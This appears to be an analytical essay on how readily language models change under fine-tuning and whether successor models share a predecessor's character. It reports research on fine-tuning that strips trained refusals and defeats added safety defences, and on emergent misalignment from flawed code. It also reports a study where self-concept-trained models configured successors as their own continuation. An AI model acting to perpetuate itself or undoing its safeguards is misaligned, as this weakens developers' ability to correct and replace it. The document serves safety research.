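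When pre-training had included very little practice with *b*, the models learned a shortcut, which was to keep counting *a* and add one. Their answers about *a* became wrong, but removing between 5 and 15 of a model's neurons was enough to restore the old ability. Jain and colleagues call this thin, local change a wrapper. With further training, these models could count *a* perfectly again after about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had never learned to do so took 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Models that had more practice with *b* in pre-training recovered the ability in only 100 to 1,000 steps.

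The researchers then repeated the test with models that write simple children's stories. They trained some models to write stories with a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave the twist out. Other models had never been trained on a story with a twist. Finally, the researchers trained all the models to write twists. The table shows the results for two models that wrote twists equally often at the start of this last stage.

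| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once wrote twists, then learned to stop | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Another model that had unlearned twists, trained at a lower learning rate, also began at 12% and rose to 44%, 81% and 81%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the individual figures are rough. The loss shows the same pattern more reliably. In the models that had once written twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

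A behavioural test at the start would not have distinguished the two models in the table. Their different histories made the first model quicker to learn in one direction, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it was quicker to learn anything else.

### Knowledge that a model never had

If a suppressed ability is easy to revive, a developer who wants lasting resistance might keep the model from learning it at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of 6.9 billion weights. They removed documents about biology with dangerous uses, which made up less than a tenth of the pre-training data, and trained on 550 billion tokens of the rest. The models did poorly on questions about the missing topic and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

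O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after pre-training. This is a lot of fine-tuning but only about 0.05% of the original training, and the researchers accept that it is not very large in absolute terms. They expect attackers to run short of good data before computing power.

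Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly defeated a defence that disrupts a model's internal handling of dangerous material, even though the articles taught nothing about that material. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores. An added defence leaves dangerous knowledge in the model for later training to uncover, whereas a filtered model has much less of it.

A trained refusal is easy to remove for a related reason. The model can already produce both the refusal and the harmful answer, so fine-tuning only has to change which one it gives, and every example trains that same change. Knowledge, by contrast, has many separate parts. Suppose a topic consists of 5,000 unrelated facts and each example teaches two. A hundred examples then cover at most 200 facts, or 4% of the topic, and learning those does little to teach the rest. This resembles the difference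 between eliciting an ability and teaching it, but here the developer created the difference deliberately by choosing the pre-training data.

Filtering pre-training data may not make a model's character resistant to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which don't require such knowledge. This is speculation, since the two sets of filtered models differed in more than the type of text removed. If they are right, removing flattering text from pre-training would do little to make a model resist learning to flatter.

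Even for knowledge, the resistance has limits. The filtered models could answer the questions when the prompt included the relevant passage. All the tests used proxies for dangerous knowledge, mostly multiple-choice questions, and a better attack might have succeeded sooner.

### One lesson in two formats

The direction of the change depends on more than the content of the data. In 2024, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to choose good chess moves. Some versions received the game so far as one continuous record in standard notation, while others received the same moves one at a time, as messages between a user and an assistant.

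Before fine-tuning, the versions with the continuous record played very differently depending on which of five wordings the instructions used. Afterwards they played almost alike. The versions with separate messages still made illegal moves more often than this group, and often chose different moves. A related model that OpenAI had tuned to complete text instead of holding conversations made illegal moves in only about 0.1 to 0.25% of positions, without any fine-tuning on chess.

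GPT-3.5 probably had much of the necessary skill already, because chess games are common online as continuous records. Fine-tuning seems to have reached that skill when the games were formatted as continuous records, but not fully when they were split into separate messages. An evaluator who tried only separate messages would have concluded that the model was hard to improve at chess. "Fine-tuning on 5,000 chess games" therefore doesn't specify an intervention class unless the format is also given.

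A later experiment trained GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, to label 256 short messages as favourable or unfavourable, and found a similar effect. The messages and judgements were always the same, but the labels were either the words "Positive" and "Negative", the digits 1 and 0, the same digits swapped, or the arbitrary words "Horizontal" and "Vertical". The models could also classify messages in French, whichever labels they had learned. But when the instructions asked for the opposite of the usual label, only models trained with "Positive" and "Negative" or the unswapped digits ever managed it. The skill was more flexible when the labels agreed with what the model had already learned.

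### When a narrow lesson changes the whole persona

Training can also change a model's behavior far outside what the data cover, as when flawed code produces emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. Pre-training data include text by many kinds of writers, and those who are careless in one matter are often careless or malicious in others. The model can fit the flawed code equally well by adopting the persona of such a writer everywhere or by writing flawed code while staying helpful about everything else, but the second option also requires it to learn when to behave badly.

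A broad change to a model can take less information to specify than a narrow one. Suppose, for illustration, that pre-training left a model with 16 personas it can readily adopt. Selecting one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. If the model must adopt it in only one of 64 kinds of conversation, specifying which kind takes another 6 bits, so the narrow change needs 10 bits in all. Nobody knows how to count a real model's personas, but the same reasoning applies wherever pre-training has tied behaviours together.

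Jain and colleagues found the same effect in a simpler setting, with models trained to count letters. A model could fit the fine-tuning data equally well by counting *b* or by counting *a* and adding one, and which method it learned depended on how much practice with *b* its pre-training had included. Flawed code is also consistent with more than one lesson, and a model's earlier training may determine which lesson requires the least change.

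But the broad change isn't always easier. That depends on the trait, the data and how much freedom the training method allows. In Drake and Eberstadt's model, full fine-tuning on flawed code mostly didn't produce the broad change, though full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice did. Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe answers spread less readily than flattery.

A more direct test would train two copies of a model until they write equally flawed code, while penalising one for any change in its answers to unrelated questions. If the penalised copy needs more examples or larger weight changes, the broad change was easier than the narrow one. Running the test at several LoRA ranks would show at which ranks this holds.

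These results complicate any measure of plasticity that tracks a single behaviour. Suppose two models learn to write flawed code after 6,000 examples, but one also becomes hostile in conversation. They are equally plastic towards flawed code, but only one is plastic towards hostility under this training. A researcher who measured only the code would miss the difference in hostility, which matters most for character.

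### Natural directions without a natural amount

A model's training history seems to make change easier in some directions than in others. Reviving a suppressed ability usually takes less training than teaching a missing one, and undoing a trained refusal takes less than supplying missing knowledge. These differences don't depend on anyone's purposes. For example, whether a story-writing model once wrote plot twists is a fact about its past, and an investigator could be wrong about it.

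A defender of the normal range might see this as support, because elasticity resembles Waddington's picture of development as a ball rolling down a valley. Pre-training would carve the valley, and movement along it would be the model's normal development.

But a change that is easy to train isn't necessarily a normal one. Fine-tuning on a few hundred unsafe replies can make an aligned model unsafe, and few people would count that as part of its ordinary development. A model's history also doesn't determine how much training to apply. Someone has to choose the amount, and in the story experiment that choice determines whether the two models look different. The model that had once written twists was 25 points ahead after 30 steps and 6 points behind after 3,000, and the 6-point gap is far too small to matter with so few stories.

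The response-curve view can use the same facts without calling any training normal. A researcher would report separate curves for separate directions, and could replace a single plasticity score p(m) with one score for each direction d:

D(m, i) ≈ p_d(m) × s(i), for every run i in direction d

For example, a model might have a high score for giving up refusals and a low one for acquiring missing knowledge. The directions would be natural categories for prediction if such separate scores predicted untested runs much better than a single score does. The chess results suggest that researchers would need to sort runs by format as well as subject.

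Sorting runs by a model's training history also requires knowing that history, and many developers don't publish their pre-training data. The trace in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* partly solves this problem, since an outsider with the weights can check how much probability a model gives to texts it may have been trained on. That check requires a comparison model that wasn't trained on those texts, and it can reveal only training that someone already suspects.

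## Whether plasticity can be part of a character that a successor shares

Developers often replace a model with a newly trained one, and users may want the new model to have the same character as the old one. Suppose a developer has two candidates to replace a retired model, and both behave as it did on every behavioural test. For example, all three models refuse the same requests and flatter users in 5% of their answers. The developer still has the retired model's weights, so it trains copies of all three on sets of flattering examples. The table gives the percentage of flattering answers after this training, averaged over enough repetitions to make chance unimportant.

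| Training examples | Retired model | Successor 1 | Successor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 32 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 98 | 98 | 99 |

Successor 1 responds to training much as the retired model did, while Successor 2 becomes a habitual flatterer after 10,000 examples. Real models could differ like this. For example, if the developer gave Successor 2 far more training against flattery, rebound might make it revert faster than the others. Does only Successor 1 have the old character, or do both?

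### The case for counting plasticity

Several everyday words for character describe how easily a person changes. An impressionable person picks up the habits of whoever is nearby, and an incorruptible one stays honest among crooks. Suppose two accountants have never falsified a record, but one would start within a month of joining a dishonest firm and the other never would. Most people would hesitate to say that they have the same character. Aristotle would probably agree, if character consists of settled states that are hard to change. But the accountants are an imperfect parallel for models, because the first accountant might start falsifying records because of a trait he already has, such as greed, while a model's response to training need not express any existing trait.

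The difference between the successors also has practical consequences. Suppose a shop fine-tunes its model on 10,000 records of staff praising customers, and these have the same effect as the developer's flattering examples. The shop's model will then flatter in 32% of its answers if it is Successor 1 and in 80% if it is Successor 2. If the developer had promised only that both models had the old character, the shop would have had no warning.

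Broad's hierarchy of dispositions offers a more theoretical reason to count plasticity as part of a character. Broad located a thing's nature in its supreme dispositions, the ones at the top of the hierarchy. An iron bar, for example, can gain and lose magnetism while remaining iron. Plasticity ranks above the tendency to flatter, so Successor 1 seems to have more of the retired model's nature than Successor 2.

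However, the hierarchy continues above plasticity. Developers can change how plastic a model is, for instance by adding a defence against later fine-tuning, so a model has a third-order disposition to become more or less plastic. Successor 1 might differ from the retired model in that disposition. All models of one architecture share some dispositions near the top of the hierarchy, such as the potential to behave in any way that some setting of their weights would produce. If both successors have the retired model's architecture, then by Broad's criterion all three models have the same nature.

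Tomas notes that Broad sometimes seems to use "supreme dispositions" to mean the defining characteristics of any substance, and at other times possibly those of simple substances. All iron bars share the defining characteristics of iron, however much the bars differ. But a character is supposed to distinguish a model from others of the same design, so supreme dispositions are the wrong place to look for it.

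The number of levels below the top depends partly on how one counts the steps, as it does with the steps from coal tar to silk. A training run on 10,000 examples in batches of 10 makes 1,000 updates to the weights. The resulting flattery is a second-order disposition of the starting model if the whole run counts as one step, and a 1,001st-order disposition if each update counts as one. Broad's hierarchy therefore gives no independent reason to stop at the level where Successor 1 matches the retired model and Successor 2 doesn't.

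### Changing a disposition and displaying it

Opponents of counting plasticity as part of a model's character argue that retraining replaces the model's dispositions rather than displaying them. Lewis mentions that glass-blowers anneal a newly made joint to make it less fragile. A blow that broke the joint would display its fragility, whereas annealing reduces it. Similarly, a model displays its candour or flattery when it responds to a user's weak essay, whereas training on 10,000 flattering examples changes that disposition. On this view, the 80% flattery rate belongs to the model that training produced, and Successor 2's own character is as candid as the retired model's.

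This is right about flattery, but the training does display Successor 2's plasticity, just as annealing displays the joint's disposition to become less fragile. So anyone who wants to exclude plasticity from character also has to claim that character includes only first-order dispositions.

Philosophers' work on finkish dispositions gives a reason to think that candour can be real even if training easily removes it, so the ease of removing Successor 2's candour doesn't show that it never had the old model's. A finkish disposition would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. Martin's device for making a dead wire live can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, even though it wouldn't conduct if touched.

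Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and is determined to cast a spell that will stop it being fragile as soon as anything strikes it. The sorcerer hasn't yet done anything to the glass, and it is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so he concludes that the sorcerer's glass is fragile too.

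Fine-tuning doesn't usually make a model's candour finkish, which would require the test of candour to change the disposition before the model answers. The test is to give the model a weak essay, and processing an essay doesn't normally change the weights. Even when a model responds to essays during reinforcement learning, it produces each answer before the program uses that answer to update the weights, so the answer shows the disposition as it was before the update.

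A finkish case would require someone to change the model between the request and the end of the answer. An operator could pause the model after a few words and load retrained weights. Lewis allows for such short delays, and gives the example of a circuit-breaker that cuts off a current before enough has flowed to electrocute anyone. By his reasoning, the watched model is as candid as an identical copy that nobody watches, whatever the operator intends.

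If a disposition can be real even though it would vanish during its own test, then Successor 2's candour can be real even though 10,000 training examples would remove it. But that doesn't prove that Successor 2 has the same character as the retired model. Lewis considers the objection that a finkish thing has two dispositions, one to give the response and another to lose the first, and that the second makes a difference to the thing's overall dispositional character. He disagrees, but his argument relies on the sorcerer's glass, where the cause of the change lies outside the glass. Successor 2's plasticity depends on its own weights, so an objector can still say that it gives Successor 2 a different character.

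Retraining also doesn't always replace the old disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts finks with masks, such as packing material that stops a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. Fine-tuning seems to have masked the old ability of Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models, since removing a few neurons restored it. Philosophers disagree, though, about whether something inside an object can mask that object's dispositions. If flattering examples only mask Successor 2's candour, the trained model is still disposed to be candid, and an engineer might restore its old behaviour with little effort. We can't tell from the percentages in the table whether this is so.

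An unchanged score also doesn't prove that a disposition survived. Lewis describes a glass that, if struck, would lose the property that makes it fragile and at once gain another that has the same effect. The glass would break, but the breaking would not display its original fragility. A firm might likewise train away a model's candour by accident and then restore it with its own examples of honest criticism. The final score would match the first, even though the model's original candour had not resisted training.

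Successors raise a similar problem, because their weights differ from their predecessor's. According to Lewis, David Armstrong identified a disposition with the property that, together with the trigger, causes the response. On this view, two models that are candid for different internal reasons have different dispositions. Elizabeth Prior and her allies identified a disposition with the property of having some property that plays this causal role, which models with very different weights can share. Lewis's analysis allows either view, but people who say that a successor has its predecessor's candour seem to assume something like Prior's.

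### Sameness over a class of training runs

If plasticity is part of character, a claim that two models have the same character needs an intervention class, just as a claim about plasticity does. Let R(m, i) be model m's score on some trait after training run i. Models m and n have the same character over class I, to within a tolerance t, if

|R(m, i) − R(n, i)| ≤ t for every trait on the list and every run i in I.

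Each class should also contain a run with no training, so that the models have to match at the start as well.

If flattery is the only trait and the tolerance is 5 points, Successor 1 shares the retired model's character across all the runs in the table. Successor 2 shares it across runs of up to 1,000 examples but not across runs of up to 10,000. Both statements about Successor 2 are true, and they require only that plasticity claims be incomplete, not the stronger theses of purpose-dependence or nihilism.

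If two models don't match on a class of runs, adding more runs to the class can't make them match, though it can end an existing match. After a million examples, all three models flatter at nearly the same rate, but Successor 2 still doesn't match on a class that allows up to a million examples, because that class includes the run with 10,000, where it differs.

The tolerance causes a problem when a successor is itself replaced. Suppose the developer replaces Successor 1 with a model that flatters 36% of the time after 10,000 examples. The new model is within 5 points of Successor 1, and Successor 1 is within 5 points of the retired model, but the new model is 6 points from the retired one. Each model in a long line could have the same character as the one before it, while the last had a very different character from the first.

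To avoid this, the developer could compare every new model with the original, but only if it keeps the original's weights. Saved answers are enough for comparing first-order behaviour on the same questions, but comparing plasticity under a new kind of training requires carrying out that training on the original model.

### Three responses and their costs

The simplest response is to leave plasticity out of character. Both successors then have the old character, and testers can confirm this without training either one. Under the definition, the class contains only the run with no training. The drawback is that knowing two models share a character doesn't help anyone predict what the next round of training will do. A tendency that five examples would erase also counts fully towards a model's character, which fits badly with the idea that character lasts. Defenders can reduce the drawback by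 describing plasticity separately, just as one can describe a fabric's colour and also how quickly it fades.

Someone who thinks that character has to last might count only a model's response to light training as part of its character. A tendency would then belong to that character only if it survived training such as a developer's minor corrections. Both successors again have the old character if "light" means up to 1,000 examples, but not if it means up to 10,000, so someone has to set the limit.

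Measuring how fast behaviour begins to change avoids the need to set a limit. Over the first 100 examples, flattery rises by an average of 0.02 percentage points per example in all three models. But this rate depends on the choice of data and learning rate, and it doesn't show the difference between the successors that matters to the shop. The response to small changes is a reasonable measure of whether a tendency is settled enough to count as character, but a poor predictor of what heavier training will do.

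A third response is to accept that sameness of character is relative to a class of training. Successor 2 then has the old character relative to runs of up to 1,000 flattering examples, but not relative to runs of up to 10,000. This describes the case accurately, but users who ask whether the new model is still like the old one probably want a single answer, and this response doesn't give one. It also lets a developer advertise "the same character" based on whichever class of training makes a successor look best.

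The choice between leaving plasticity out of character and indexing sameness of character to training is partly about words. One developer might say that Successor 2 has the old character but would lose it after 10,000 flattering examples, while another might say that it has the old character only over smaller training runs. Both would predict the same result for every experiment in the table. The wording matters when people rely on the phrase "same character" alone, as the shop did, because the first developer could truthfully use it without the warning about training.

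### How recent accounts apply to successors

Recent accounts of AI character and identity mostly address other questions, so placing them among these responses requires inference.

The behavioural definition by Ward and colleagues fits best with leaving plasticity out, because it is based only on a model's responses to a given distribution of inputs. But it does cover a kind of change within a conversation. Ward and colleagues call a trait stationary if it stays the same during an interaction and reflective if it mirrors the model's earlier behaviour in it. They found that truthfulness and harmfulness could be roughly stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. If truthfulness is reflective, a model that has just given several false answers will tend to give more, even though its weights haven't changed.

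Ward and colleagues tie character to a distribution of inputs, so whether two models share a character depends on the inputs chosen, even before anyone considers training. Two models might match on medical questions and differ on legal ones. Leaving plasticity out of character therefore removes the dependence on the choice of training but not the dependence on the choice of inputs.

Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, begins with users' sense that some writing is typical of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Loi argues that users may recognise a character without identifying the model, conversation or process that has it, just as an experienced listener can recognise David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo without knowing who is playing. Another company's model might reproduce Claude's character, and a single continuing conversation might lose it.

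This argument depends on whether judges could recognise Claude's manner in unfamiliar tasks without its name or familiar phrases to guide them. If they could, the best explanation might be a real and predictable set of dispositions. Loi does not claim that anyone has shown this, and accepts that many such judgements may rest on a stereotype.

Both successors could have the retired model's character in Loi's sense, since users could recognise it in either. Loi expects a real character to support predictions under new conditions, but the proposed tests vary the task, the prompt and the context, not the training. Loi's account therefore seems to leave plasticity out, though this is an inference. Loi also suggests that users may be attached to a recognisable character rather than to the system that produces it. Loi gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI tried to retire. Some users objected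 to losing a model they found warmer, and OpenAI restored access. Users who missed the retired model might be equally happy with either successor until further training turned Successor 2 into a flatterer.

Other accounts are about what counts as the same AI self, which is a different question from whether two models have the same character. Loi reports that Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider whether patterns of internal activity associated with a persona could mark the boundaries of a mind. On both versions of their proposal, such a mind belongs to a single model, so neither successor could have the retired model's mind, even if it had exactly the same character.

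Loi also describes work by Douglas and colleagues (2026), who distinguish six possible boundaries for an AI self: its weights, a running instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, or a system that includes the model's surroundings. The successors don't have the retired model's weights, but both belong to its lineage, and whether they share its character depends on what character includes. The list most resembles the response that indexes sameness, though this is an inference, because the six boundaries differ in what counts as the self, while the indexed kinds of character differ in how much training a match has to survive.

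In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models to adopt different boundaries of the self. In the training dialogues, "I" referred to the model's weights, its running process, its family of models, its goal or its stable preferences. Each self-conception had 1,200 short dialogues, which described what the self was and when it would end but stated no wishes or value judgements.

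The preference version comes closest to a self made of character. Under its definition, preferences are "the dispositions you have", anything with the same preferences is the same self, and a change of preferences produces a different individual. If these preferences are first-order, both successors count as the retired model, and training that changes Successor 2's preferences produces a different self. That would fit with excluding plasticity from character, but this too is an inference, because "the dispositions you have" could include second-order dispositions.

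The training greatly changed the models' answers. When Hao and Ho described an identical deployment elsewhere, the original models referred to it as themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. Models trained on the preference definition did so in 83% of responses, and models trained on the running-process definition did so in none. Models trained on the preference definition approved 84% of proposals to hand their work to an identical deployment, but 13% of proposals to hand it to an unrelated one. When these models could choose how to configure a more capable successor, they made it their own continuation in 43% of responses, compared with 4% for the original models.

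A model's own opinion is therefore weak evidence about whether a successor shares its character. The same models gave nearly opposite answers depending on which definition brief training had taught them, so the retired model's judgment about Successor 2 might mainly reflect its training. Hao and Ho also did not test a successor with the same preferences but a different response to training. Their two substitutes were either identical to the model in every respect or different in every respect.

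The experiment used hypothetical choices and trained each version only once. Hao and Ho have not tested whether the self-conceptions would survive further training, so a successor might inherit its predecessor's self-conception and then lose it the first time a customer fine-tunes the model.
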